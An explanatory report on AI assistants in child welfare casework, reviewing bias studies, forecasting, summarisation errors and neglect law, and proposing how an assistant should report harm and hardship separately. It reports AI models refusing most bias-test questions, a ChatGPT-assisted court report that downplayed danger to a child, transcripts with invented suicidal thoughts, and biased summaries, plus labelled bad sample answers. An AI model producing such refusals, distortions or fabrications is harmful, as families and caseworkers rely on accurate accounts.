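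A much larger medical study by Omar and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, suggests harsher treatment. In more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models, patients labelled as homeless were among those more often directed to urgent care or invasive treatment without a clinical reason.

The preference for poor applicants and the higher risk ratings for poor children may come from the same tendency. A model that strongly associates poverty with difficulty could give a poor applicant extra credit and also rate a poor child as more likely to come to harm. Such a model might exaggerate the dangers in the nine-year-old's home when a caseworker asks about them, and excuse too much when asked why the home is in that state. Nobody has tested this on casework, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that every model needs to go easier on poor families. An instruction to do so could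 improve the answer in version A, where a neighbour sleeps in the home, and make it worse in version B, where the children are alone.

How often models show class bias also varies widely. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested 13 models on 240 questions that forced a choice between people of two social classes, such as which of them to hire based on their clothes. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a biased answer to one question (0.42%) and Mistral Small to 81 (33.75%), while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fell between 5% and just over 7%. Questions about lifestyle, which included clothing, appearance and diet, drew biased answers 25% of the time, compared with 2% for education and under 1% for crime. The lifestyle result is a little worrying for casework, because case notes often mention dirty clothes and empty fridges.

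These rates do not show which class the models favoured, because any unjustified choice counted as biased. The highest rate for any pair of classes, 19%, was for choices between upper-class and upper-middle-class people, neither of whom is poor. Refusing to choose counted as unbiased, which helps explain the low rates for the Claude models, since they refused more than 80% of the time. An assistant that summarises a file cannot avoid choosing, because it has to decide which facts to include and how to word them.

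Kumar and colleagues also report that indirect signs of class, such as a person's job or neighbourhood, can lead to biased answers without triggering a refusal, although the questions they describe name the classes outright. If they are right, low bias scores on tests that name classes are weak evidence of how a model will treat case files, where nearly all the poverty markers are indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since these tests, and the old results don't show whether the new models have the same biases.

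### Predicting what an agency will do

Wilkins and Bennett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, compared GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT when it launched in 2022, with 581 practising social workers. Both answered the same questions about 12 anonymised referrals that one English council had received in 2020. The questions were whether the council took no further action, assessed the family or removed the child at once, and whether the child was on a protection plan within 12 weeks. The model and the social workers gave each possible outcome a percentage.

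The researchers marked the answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For each possible outcome, one takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score for the question is the sum of these squares:

> Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a social worker gives an assessment a 60% chance, no further action 12%, emergency removal 2% and something else 26%, and the council then carries out an assessment. The score is 0.4² + 0.12² + 0.02² + 0.26², or about 0.24. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2. Answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. (The paper's own worked example gives 0.32 for the same forecast, because it lumps together the three outcomes that did not occur. That would change the scale of the scores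 but not the comparison, provided the researchers scored everybody in the same way.)

GPT-3.5 averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49 (lower is better), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Neither score is impressive, because answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The best social worker scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55. According to the abstract, the model beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the published scores show ten wins, one tie and one loss. The loss was on a police referral about possible child sexual exploitation, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 and the social workers 0.48. With so few referrals, this loss may also be due to chance.

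OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times, and a current model might well do better. But a better score would not necessarily mean better judgement about children, because none of the questions was about whether a child came to harm. Most were about what officials would do, such as hold a strategy meeting, take the child into care or arrest the father. Others were about whether parents would cooperate, such as by letting a social worker visit. If the council was quicker to act on reports about poor families, a forecaster who expected this would score better than one who judged the danger correctly. The Allegheny score has the same weakness, since its developers trained it to predict removals.

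Wilkins and Bennett suggest that some social workers may have said what they themselves would do with the referral instead of predicting what the council would do. That would make their forecasts less accurate, but it wouldn't mean they were worse at social work. Only one of the 12 referrals, from a school, was mainly about neglect, so the study provides almost no evidence about how GPT-3.5 handled hardship.

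### Errors in summaries and court reports

Most agencies ask assistants for drafts and summaries rather than forecasts, and a draft can do damage without giving any opinion. In 2023 the child protection department in the Australian state of Victoria discovered that a worker had used ChatGPT to help write a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. Staff had been told that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The court report treated the doll as a strength, evidence that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

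*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, concluded that the worker's report had played down the danger to the child. About a week after the worker submitted the report, a legal officer noticed something was wrong. The errors did not change what the department or the court decided.

Reports of this kind assess what parents do well, so a writer who forgets what this toy was for could easily list it as a strength. Nothing suggests that this family was poor, but the same mistake could easily happen with hardship. In version B of the nine-year-old's case, a draft could list "older sibling at home overnight" as a source of support for the two-year-old without saying anything untrue.

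The Victorian department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. These figures measure possible use rather than errors, and a website visit or an odd turn of phrase is weak evidence. The department disputed that the investigation had found any staff using AI to write about sensitive matters. OVIC replied that it had found, on the balance of probabilities, that this happened with the court report.

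In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to stop child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block a list of them until 5 November 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether the department has kept the blocks, lifted them or approved a tool of its own.

British councils have moved in the other direction. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director, spoke to social workers and to the people who buy and evaluate these tools in 17 local authorities. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic because the tools gave them more time with families. But social workers had also caught some serious mistakes, including gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. The time they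 spent checking each draft ranged from a few minutes to hours.

Somebody noticed these mistakes, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed. Parker makes the good point that a social worker may find a slight but persistent bias much harder to spot than a false statement.

The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes research that found a bias of this sort. Sam Rickman took real case notes on 617 adults receiving care, swapped the person's gender, and had language models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to omit similar needs in women or make them sound less serious. Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, used the same language for both. Newer versions of both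 models have since come out.

The bias in Gemma's summaries can be detected only by comparing the two versions, so nobody could have found it by reading a single summary. It matters because councils allocate care according to need, and a social worker may judge need from the summary. Because Llama 3's results differed from Gemma's, a council also can't rely on a test of a model other than the one it uses.

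Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with poverty in place of gender, and it would be harder to do well. Researchers can change "he" to "she" without altering the facts of a case. To take the poverty out of the nine-year-old's file, they would have to rewrite the power cut, the hunger and perhaps the mother's night shifts, and some of those details are also evidence about the children's safety.

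Case notes can differ between groups before any model reads them. *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field et al., 2023) studied 3.1 million notes that child protection staff in one American county wrote between about 2010 and 2020. Words about behaviour, punishment and basic needs, including "housing" and "shelter", were more common in notes about Black families, and words about drugs were more common in those about white families. Some of this must reflect real differences in why agencies dealt with the families. Some is style, since caseworkers often quote people, and some notes have "whooped" where others would have "spanked". A model that summarises the notes takes in both the real differences and the differences in style.

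Field and colleagues then tested language tools that predate the current generation of chatbots. All four tools for finding people's names missed a larger share of Black clients than of white clients. In case notes, the weakest found 61% of Black clients' first names and 73% of white clients', and the best found 96% and 98%. A caseworker who used such a tool to look for relatives who could take in a child might miss the child's aunt. The better tools reduced the gap to a couple of percentage points, but that still amounts to thousands of names across millions of notes.

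They also added words from old notes to the county's risk model. This did not widen the model's racial gaps, but it tended to raise the score of any family that already had notes on file. An agency has notes on the families it has dealt with before, so the text could add visibility bias to the score. A language model that reads a thick file might also overrate the family's risk, but this experiment used a simpler model and doesn't show whether it would.

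### What models can find in case notes

Some agencies want a model only to find things, such as every mention of a gun or a drug in ten years of notes. This sounds safer than asking for judgement, and for some kinds of fact it is. Researchers test it by comparing the model's answers with those of a person who reads the same notes. They usually report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

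> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Moon and colleagues measured how well Llama 3.1 could follow families' progress at the Canadian agency. The model summarised each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases, then judged whether the note showed work on an activity in the family's service plan. In cases that closed within about five months, it agreed with a human reader on 80% of notes. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.60. In cases that lasted between roughly eight and thirteen months, kappa fell to 0.40. The model missed relevant notes at about the same rate in both groups, but it wrongly flagged 47% of irrelevant notes in the longer cases, compared with 27% in the shorter ones.

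Most of the errors had recognisable causes. If a plan said that a family would work on "enhancing their support system", which has a specific meaning in social work, the model might count any note that mentioned support. The researchers had removed people's names for privacy, so if the plan required one parent to do something, the model accepted a note in which anybody did it. It also failed to recognise the initials of a hospital or the name of a mental health form. In the longer cases, circumstances often changed and made the plan out of date. For example, a parent who was supposed to work on communicating with a child might be under house arrest and unable to visit.

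For some notes, even the people doing the checking were unsure of the right answer. One family's plan called for the agency to bring in a mediator for two separated parents, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly mediating. Whether that counted as progress depended on what a caseworker's job was thought to include. A newer model would probably learn the hospital's initials, but it could not determine from the notes whether the plan had progressed.

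Models do much better with things caseworkers name outright. *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (2025) compares models that an agency can run on its own computers, without sending files to outside companies. The best had about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and outperformed models up to eight times its size. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to identify which drugs were mentioned in investigation records from a Midwestern state.

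| What the model looked for | Kappa | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants, sedatives | 0.94 to 1.00 | Perron and colleagues |
| Any substance problem, opioids, firearms | 0.93 to 0.96 | *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* |
| Domestic violence | 0.74 | *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* |
| Hallucinogens | 0.63 | Perron and colleagues |
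| Progress on a plan, shortest cases | 0.60 | Moon and colleagues |
| Inhalants | 0.42 | Perron and colleagues |
| Progress on a plan, long cases | 0.40 | Moon and colleagues |

The studies chose their records differently, so small gaps between their results mean little. But the broad pattern is believable, because "heroin" and "Suboxone" rarely refer to anything but the drugs, while a note can describe domestic violence without using the term.

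The result for inhalants bears most on poverty. Only 35% of the records that the model flagged for inhalant abuse described it. Perron and colleagues attribute this partly to words such as "gas", "spray", "paint" and "cleaning products", which are common in descriptions of homes and household hazards. A model that matches words could mistake a note about poor housing, such as one that mentions a gas heater and peeling paint, for evidence of inhalant abuse. In one record, the model classed cocaine and heroin as inhalants because the note mentioned tubes for inhaling drugs.

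This problem is worse when the danger is rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes inhalant abuse. If a model finds that record and wrongly flags two of the other 999, it has made only two mistakes in 1,000 records, but two thirds of its flags are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any rare danger an agency might ask an assistant to look for across many files.

The model in this study had to quote the words that supported each answer, and 93% of its quotations appeared in the record exactly, while the rest were close paraphrases. This lets a caseworker check an answer in seconds. When the researchers ran about 15,000 records through the model twice, between 1% and 8% of the answers changed, depending on the category. They tested false alarms much more thoroughly than omissions, so it is less certain how much the model misses.

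Nobody has published comparable figures for hardship. *Benchmarking Local Large Language Models for Child Welfare Text Analysis* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, includes housing instability among five things that ten models had to find. Several models reached reliability above 0.80 on some tasks, but housing posed "unique challenges" because the signs ranged from homelessness to a passing mention of frequent moves. The abstract gives no separate score for housing, which is also not among the four categories in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*. So the research has covered drugs, guns and violence quite well, but has barely covered the signs that a family is short of money. An assistant built around what these models do well could write a summary that describes a mother's drinking accurately but leaves out her eviction.

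Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the model had read the note as a person would. If a caseworker wrote that a neighbour was worried about "possible drug use", a model could identify the remark correctly and still pass on a rumour. The risk is greater with opinions than with drug names. Stoll, Jud and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessment tasks*, had models judge from case reports whether parents were cooperating, and the largest reached 89% accuracy. But the reports contain the worker's side of the relationship. As with the Washington State ratings, a wary mother may come across as uncooperative, and a more accurate model will repeat that impression more reliably.

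A model would probably easily find the power cut and the two earlier reports in the nine-year-old's file. The most important detail, who sleeps in the home at night, may take up only half a sentence of the school's report. No study has yet measured how often a model keeps such a detail when it summarizes a file full of unpaid bills.

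## Answering the caseworker

A caseworker who opens the nine-year-old's file might ask the assistant, "How worried should I be?" The answer has to deal with the hunger, the unpaid bill, the earlier reports and the score of 17. Nobody has published a trial comparing ways of answering, so the choice depends on indirect evidence, the law, and what the caseworker can do with the answer.

### Four possible rules

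An assistant could use everything in the file that predicts harm, including signs of poverty. The best argument for this rule is that missing a danger can lead to a child's death, and hardship does help predict harm. Jones Harden and Berger cite an analysis of three large studies in which economic hardship was the most consistent predictor of both agency involvement and neglect reported by parents. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Income Support Helps Families Meet Children's Needs* reports that hardship predicts contact with the child welfare system even after researchers control for other risk factors.

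The main weakness is that a difference between groups is weak evidence about one family. AEI's *Poverty Isn't Neglect and Money Isn't Always the Answer*, an opinion piece, calculates that more than 94% of poor American children had no substantiated report in 2022, though the share would be lower over a whole childhood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small children spend nights alone in 3% of reported poor families and 1% of reported better-off ones. The rate is three times as high in the poor families, but 97 of every 100 of them don't leave small children alone at night. Once the caseworker has asked who sleeps in the home, the family's income adds nothing on that point. Unlike a risk tool, a language model also has no fitted weights for an unpaid bill or a missed appointment, so telling it to use every signal means, in practice, letting it use whatever associations it picked up in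 training.

A second possibility is to hide poverty markers before the model reads the file. A model can't mark a family down for information it isn't given, and an agency can check that the information is gone. There is some evidence that hiding such information changes what human caseworkers do. Beltrano (2026), in *Exploring Anti-Black Racism and Classism in Child Welfare Worker Decision-Making*, randomly assigned Canadian child welfare workers to read one of four versions of a case of alleged neglect. The full version said that the mother was Black and had a low socio-economic status, another left out both facts, and the other two used other combinations. Workers who read the full version were about three times as likely to recommend a safety plan for the children as those who read the version without race or class.

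That is a big difference, but the evidence is weak. The study is a conference abstract that describes its sample as small without giving the size. The comparison removed race and class together, so it can't show which of them mattered. A safety plan can also help or burden a family, depending on what is in it, and the abstract gives no reason to think either group judged the danger correctly. Beltrano also found that workers who were less aware of classism were more likely to judge the children unsafe and recommend protection services, though this is only a correlation.

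Hiding information is much harder in a real file than in a vignette. Deleting the power cut and the mother's night job from version A, where a neighbour sleeps in the home, makes the family look worse. The file then shows a hungry child in dirty clothes, two earlier reports, and a mother who is away at night for no stated reason. Hardship often explains an item that would otherwise suggest neglect, and a caseworker who can't see the hardship can't offer help with it. Hunger is both a poverty marker and evidence of harm, so no agency should hide it. Hiding makes more sense for details that explain nothing about the child's situation, such as the reputation of the family's street.

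Or the assistant could keep everything and report evidence of harm, hardship and unknowns separately. The caseworker can then see that a child was alone at night, that the mother has no money for childcare, and that nobody has asked about relatives, without one fact affecting how they read the others. This also fits the legal requirements, as the next part explains. But sorting the facts requires judgement. An assistant that lists two children alone all night under "hardship: lack of childcare" has excused the danger by its choice of heading. Separate lists can also make a trivial item look as important as a grave one, and the caseworker may still add everything up in the old way.

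Finally, the assistant could decline to estimate risk at all. This is the most modest rule, and there is a good case for it. No published study shows that a language model can estimate the chance that a child will come to harm, and GPT-3.5's forecasts in Wilkins and Bennett's study were mostly about what officials would do. But a caseworker with 30 open cases may take a refusal to mean that nothing is urgent. Any summary of the file would also convey a view of the risk, even without an estimate. In version B, where the children are alone, refusing to comment would be dangerous.

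Separate reporting is the best of these rules for most casework, but it should borrow one part of the last rule, that the assistant should not make up an overall rating such as "high risk" or "7 out of 10". If the file contains a score from a tool that the agency has tested, the assistant can report the score and explain what it predicts. Even without a rating, the assistant should still point out facts such as a two-year-old having no adult in the home.

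### Neglect laws that exclude poverty

In most American states, a parent's lack of money is relevant to whether neglect occurred. *Child Welfare and Child Support* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that as many as 19 states have no explicit exemption for parents who cannot afford to provide for a child, so at least 31 have one. The count comes from a database of state policies. The latest edition of that database covers June 2023 to July 2024, according to the *SCAN 2023 codebook* (National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect).

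Two more states have since changed their laws. The Alliance for Early Success's *2025 Policy Progress Across 50 States and DC* (2026) reports that Maine amended its statute in 2025 to distinguish poverty more clearly from abuse and neglect. Arizona followed in 2026. Neither state had a poverty exclusion in the definitions quoted in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Survey of State Definitions of Child Neglect* (2024), so probably about 33 states now have one. Other counts are lower, partly because they are older and partly because it isn't always clear what counts as an exclusion. The Penn State Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative found 29 in 2022.

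Arizona's law is among the broadest. It previously defined neglect as a parent's inability or unwillingness to provide supervision, food, clothing, shelter or medical care, if this put the child at substantial risk of harm. Under Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2041* (2026), a parent who is unable to provide these things has not neglected the child if "the inability is due solely to a lack of financial resources". No one voted against the bill on the floor of either chamber (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2041*, 2026), and the Arizona Legislature lists it as effective from 12 September 2026.

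The word "solely" limits laws like this to cases where poverty is the only ground. *Distinguishing Family Poverty from Child Neglect* (Gupta-Kagan, 2024) draws on a study by the legal scholar Michele Estrin Gilman, who found that parents rarely win with a "poverty defense". Courts easily find another ground, such as "immaturity", "poor decision-making" or "instability", which Gilman calls euphemisms for poverty. Gupta-Kagan, a law professor who wants far-reaching change in the system, reviewed later cases and found much the same. The defence helps in some clear cases, often only after a lower court has kept the family apart for a long time, but it usually fails when poverty is combined with something else.

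The exclusions also cover different things. New York's applies to food, clothing, shelter, education and medical care but not to supervision, while Arizona's includes supervision. Suppose the mother in version B leaves her children alone because she cannot pay anyone to watch them. The two-year-old would be in the same danger in both states, but the exclusion could help the mother only in Arizona, and only if money were the sole reason she left them alone.

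An assistant has to distinguish danger to a child from neglect, which is a legal conclusion about the parent. The caseworker must deal with the danger tonight, even if the state's lawyers later decide that the mother did not neglect the child.

In Florida, Iowa and Kentucky, a parent who fails to provide food or shelter can be neglectful if they could afford to provide it, or if someone offered them the means and the child still went without. Indiana also includes parents who fail to seek help. A summary should therefore record who offered what, when, and how the parent responded. For example, "Mother declined services" is not enough if she needed food and was offered a parenting class.

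Lawmakers have tried to separate neglect from poverty more sharply by asking whether the parent refused to provide for the child. *Kansas could change the definition of neglect for foster care* (The Beacon, 2025) describes a bill under which an empty fridge would count as neglect only if, for example, the parents refused to buy food or spent their last $20 on cigarettes. This test is workable for food but fits other dangers badly. The article reports that critics asked about a parent who is high on drugs, who may be leaving a child unsafe without refusing anything. The president of the state's prosecutors' association opposed the bill because she thought its wording would create loopholes.

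Gupta-Kagan thinks no legal test can reliably separate poverty from neglect, and that the best way to tell them apart is to give the family the money or help it lacks and see whether the concern goes away. This is a strong argument where the problem is an unpaid bill or a dirty home. In one Iowa case he discusses, an appeal court approved the removal of a six-year-old from a home with rubbish and animal faeces in several rooms. The court noted that the mother had been given many chances to clean it, but did not require the state to help her. A dissenting judge pointed out that money could have paid for a cleaner. But the approach is no use for a danger that could hurt a child before anybody sees whether the help has worked, and most investigated families have problems that money alone will not solve.

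Recent laws go some way towards putting help first. Since October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, states that take certain federal funds must describe their policies for preventing children from being separated from their parents solely because of poverty, including how they train caseworkers on those policies and give families access to short-term help. States may spend the funds on one-off needs such as rent, utility bills, transport and food. Washington, DC, went further this summer. Children's Law Center's *Decades Later, DC's Neglect Law Gets Critical Update* (2026) explains that the city's new statute focuses on the child's condition rather than the parent's, and requires the government to provide resources such as housing or food if these would keep the child safely at home. The centre helped draft the law, so its praise is not independent, and it is too early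 to know how courts will apply the law.

### Professional guidance

Social work standards treat poverty as something to act on. The US National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics gives the profession a particular duty to people living in poverty. The British Association of Social Workers' practice guide on poverty encourages social workers to talk to families about money and help them get what they are entitled to. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Separating Poverty from Neglect* (2024), a practice brief from the US Children's Bureau's information service, calls for a move away from "surveilling and separating families experiencing poverty" and towards working with other services to meet their needs. It also warns that none of its strategies is a quick fix.

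Caseworkers should still respond to danger when a family is poor. One reason not to hide poverty from the assistant is that social workers are supposed to help with hardship, so they have to know about it.

The wording of neglect laws leaves caseworkers plenty of room for judgement. Casey Family Programs' *Analysis of state definitions of child neglect*, a review of the statutes in force in 2021, found that 49 states included a failure to provide necessities and that many definitions did not mention harm. Some used phrases such as "stable home environment" or "clean and proper home". Casey, a foundation that wants fewer children in foster care, worries that vague terms let caseworkers decide cases by personal preference. A language model's preferences could influence cases in the same way, which is a good reason for the assistant to describe the home and leave words like "stable" and "proper"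 to the caseworker and the court.

### Law on automated decisions and high-risk AI

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and seriously affects them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. If an assistant rated every family and caseworkers nearly always followed its ratings, those ratings might also count as automated decisions, even if a caseworker signed each form.

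The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It allows more automated decisions if people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which are common in child protection files. The British test is whether a human had "meaningful" involvement, and it is hard to see how a caseworker could meaningfully review a rating without the facts behind it.

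The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. These systems include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The Act's list does not expressly name child protection investigations. A tool that does only a narrow clerical or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. An assistant that corrects spelling may therefore be exempt, while one that rates a claimant's honesty may not be. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so an agency should check which date applies to it.

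The United States has no comparable general federal law, but constitutional protections still apply. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare agency has had to give recipients notice and a chance to be heard before it ends their benefits. A claimant can answer a specific discrepancy, such as "you declared €270 less than your employer recorded", much more easily than "the system rated your claim as suspicious".

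### What AI providers allow

The companies that supply the models also have rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has a similar rule about decisions that damage people's rights, and it lists social welfare as one of the areas covered. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions in fields such as law and health care, but the 2025 version applies this only to products the public uses directly, so it might not cover an internal tool for caseworkers.

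Providers revise these policies often, so an agency should read the current version. A model that the agency runs on its own computers may come with a looser licence.

All these rules require a human decision-maker, but they specify little about what that person should see. Under these rules, a caseworker who reads only "high risk, investigate" has reviewed the output. To have good grounds for disagreeing with it, the caseworker would have to read the file.

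### Building the answer

The assistant can follow a fixed procedure for separate reporting. The steps below are in the order the assistant should work through them. The caseworker should read the results in a different order.

1. List the observed facts, each with its source and date. "The school reported on Monday that the child arrived hungry" is a fact with a source. "Ongoing concerns about nutrition" is neither. If the person who made the report was repeating something, the assistant should name whoever saw it, or write that the file does not identify them.

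2. Mark each fact as harm evidence, hardship or both. Some items are neither, including a risk score and the bare number of earlier reports. The assistant should list these separately and explain what they are, so that they don't pass for things that happened to a child.

3. For each ambiguous item, name the question that would settle it. Poverty can produce a risk signal in several ways, and the right question depends on which of them is plausible. It should be something the caseworker can ask today. "Explore the family's functioning" fails this test.

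4. Match each hardship to a supportive action. An unpaid electricity bill calls for an emergency payment or an arrangement with the supplier. A budgeting course would not turn the lights on. The assistant should suggest only help that the agency or a local service really offers, and should check that the family qualifies where it can.

5. Move any immediate danger to the top. It should come before the background and before any caveat about poverty, in words that a tired person can't misread. If nothing in the file points to immediate danger, the assistant should write that, and add what it would need to know to be surer.

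6. Leave the decision to the caseworker. The assistant can set out the options and the facts that bear on each. It should not write that the family "meets the threshold" for an investigation, or draft a finding of neglect before the caseworker has made one.

Applied to the nine-year-old's case, the first three steps give something like this:

| What the school or the agency recorded | Type | Question to ask |
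|---|---|---|
| Child arrives at school hungry | Both | What did the children eat yesterday, and is there food for tonight? |
| Child's clothes are dirty | Hardship, unless the child has sores or an infection | Can the family wash clothes anywhere? |
| Power off for three weeks | Hardship; also harm evidence if the home is cold or unsafe | How does the family heat, cook and light the home? |
| Version A: a neighbour sleeps in the home | Neither; it may protect the children | Is the neighbour there every night the mother works? |
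| Version B: no adult is there while the mother works | Harm evidence | Is she working tonight, and who could stay? |
| Two earlier reports, closed without findings | Neither | What did each caller see? |
| Risk score of 17 out of 20 | Neither | Which tool produced it, and what does it predict? |

Most of the mistakes an assistant could make here are in the middle column. Some items can change type. A power cut starts as hardship, but if the mother is using candles near a two-year-old, or a camping stove indoors, it is also a danger that needs attention before the power is restored.

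### Model answers for the two versions

For version A, a good answer could read:

> Nothing in the file shows that the children are alone or injured. The school reports that an adult neighbour sleeps in the home while the mother works nights. Could you confirm that the neighbour will be there on the mother's next shift? The nine-year-old came to school hungry, so I would check today that both children have food. The power has been off for three weeks, so I would also ask how the family is cooking, heating and lighting the home, and whether anything they use could cause a fire. Food, an emergency payment towards the electricity bill and somewhere to wash clothes would address the problems the school describes. The file does not show whether anyone has offered these. The agency closed two earlier reports without findings. The file does not include what the callers saw, so I suggest reading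 the original reports. The risk score of 17 may already count them.

The last sentence is a small warning, which takes up one line and comes after the children's needs. When an assistant should include such a warning is a separate question. The answer also avoids promising that the children are safe, because it relies on the school's account of the neighbour, which may be out of date.

For version B, the order changes:

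> This is urgent. The school reports that a nine-year-old and a two-year-old are alone at home while their mother works nights. If she is working tonight, an adult needs to be with them before she leaves. Please call her now, and ask how often this happens and whether a relative or friend could stay tonight. If you can't reach her or arrange an adult, follow the agency's emergency procedure. Paid night-time childcare might be a longer-term solution. The nine-year-old also came to school hungry, and the power has been off for three weeks, so both children need food and a safe source of heat and light today.

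This answer leaves out the score and the earlier reports because neither affects what has to happen tonight. The caseworker can ask for them tomorrow. The answer mentions childcare as a remedy but does not offer the mother's lack of money as a reason to wait.

A bad answer to version A treats hardship as danger:

> This family shows a long-standing pattern of neglect. The mother fails to feed or clean her child, has allowed the electricity to be cut off and leaves her children with a neighbour overnight. Two previous reports and a risk score of 17 confirm the concerns. An investigation is recommended.

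Nearly every phrase here goes beyond what the file shows. Nobody knows yet whether the mother failed to feed the child or had no food to give. "Allowed" implies that she had a choice about the power cut, and she may not have had one. The summary counts the neighbour against her, though the neighbour is the best evidence that the children are safe at night. It probably also counts the earlier reports twice.

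A bad answer to version B excuses danger as hardship:

> This is a hard-working mother under severe financial pressure. She works nights to support her family, and her older child helps look after the younger one. Earlier reports found no neglect, and scores like this often reflect poverty. A food bank referral and help with the electricity bill would be appropriate.

This answer is kinder, but it could get a child killed. It describes a nine-year-old who is alone with a toddler as a helper, and it treats two reports closed without findings as proof that no neglect occurred. According to Penn State's brief, 73% of child maltreatment deaths involve neglect, and many of the children had earlier allegations that agencies judged unfounded. The food bank and the help with the bill are sensible suggestions, but they should come after the arrangements for tonight.

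### How wording changes the meaning

The record of a visit could read "failed to provide food" or "no food in the home on Tuesday; benefits stopped on the 3rd". "Failed to provide" is close to the statutory language in nearly every state, so a caseworker who copies it from a summary has already written part of a finding of neglect. It also leaves out the date, so the reader can't tell whether the fridge was empty once or is always empty. The longer version lets the reader check both facts and find out why the payments stopped.

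Courts can reach opposite results on details like these. Gupta-Kagan describes two illustrations from a draft of the *Restatement of Children and the Law*, an influential summary of the law that American legal scholars are preparing for judges. In one, parents spend what little they have on alcohol, and their poverty is no defence. In the other, poverty is a defence because a computer glitch stops the parents' benefits, the local food bank turns them away and the children briefly go short of food. A case summary that describes both families only as having "failed to provide food" omits the facts that distinguish them.

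The same thing happens with other phrases, and not always to the parent's disadvantage:

| Draft | Closer to what the file records | What the draft did |
|---|---|---|
| Mother refuses to engage | Mother missed two appointments; both letters went to her old address | Turned an absence into a refusal |
| Unstable housing history | The family moved three times in a year, twice after rent increases | Made the moves sound like a trait |
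| Mother made poor choices about childcare | Mother left the children with a cousin, who went out at 9 p.m. | Replaced an event with a verdict |
| Family experiencing childcare difficulties | A police officer found no adult in the home at 2 a.m. | Hid a danger |

Concrete wording can still mislead if it puts two facts side by side. "No food in the home on Tuesday" next to "benefits stopped on the 3rd" suggests that the family had no food because the benefits stopped. That is likely if Tuesday was the 10th and the family had no other income, but less likely if Tuesday was the 4th or the mother had been paid the day before. If the file doesn't settle the question, the assistant should add a sentence such as "The file does not show whether she had other money that week" and put the question on the caseworker's list.

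When a strong word comes from someone else, such as a teacher who called the child's clothes "filthy", the assistant should keep it in quotation marks and attribute it to that person. Ohio's statute refers to a home that is "filthy and unsanitary", so without the quotation marks a reader could take the word for the agency's own assessment. If the teacher described nothing more specific, the assistant should tell the caseworker, because a call to the school may reveal whether "filthy" meant a week-old stain or lice.

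## Deciding when to warn that a signal may reflect poverty

The model answer to version A, in which a neighbour sleeps in the home, ends with a warning that the score of 17 may already count the two earlier reports. The answer to version B, in which the children are alone at night, has no such warning, even though the score and the reports are the same. An assistant needs a rule for when to include the warning. If it put a warning about poverty on every poor family's file, most caseworkers would stop reading the warnings. Those who kept reading might fail to act on a real danger because the assistant had suggested that the problem was only money.

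### A test for each warning

The assistant should warn when the suggested action would change if hardship alone explained the poverty marker. The file or the caseworker's request may suggest an action such as opening an investigation or stopping a payment. To check whether a warning is needed, the assistant sets the marker aside and asks whether the rest of the file still justifies the action. If it does, a warning can't improve the decision.

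Suppose a caseworker on version A asks the assistant to help draft the grounds for an investigation into "chronic neglect". If the assistant sets aside the dirty clothes, the earlier reports and the score, the file describes a hungry child in a home without power. Food and an emergency payment would help more than an investigation, so the assistant should warn the caseworker that the signals may reflect poverty. In version B, setting aside such signals still leaves a two-year-old with no adult in the home at night, so the appropriate action doesn't change.

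| In the file | Suggested action | If hardship alone explained it | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor allegation, and a high score from a tool that counts use of public services | Investigate because of the score | Judge the allegation by itself | Yes |
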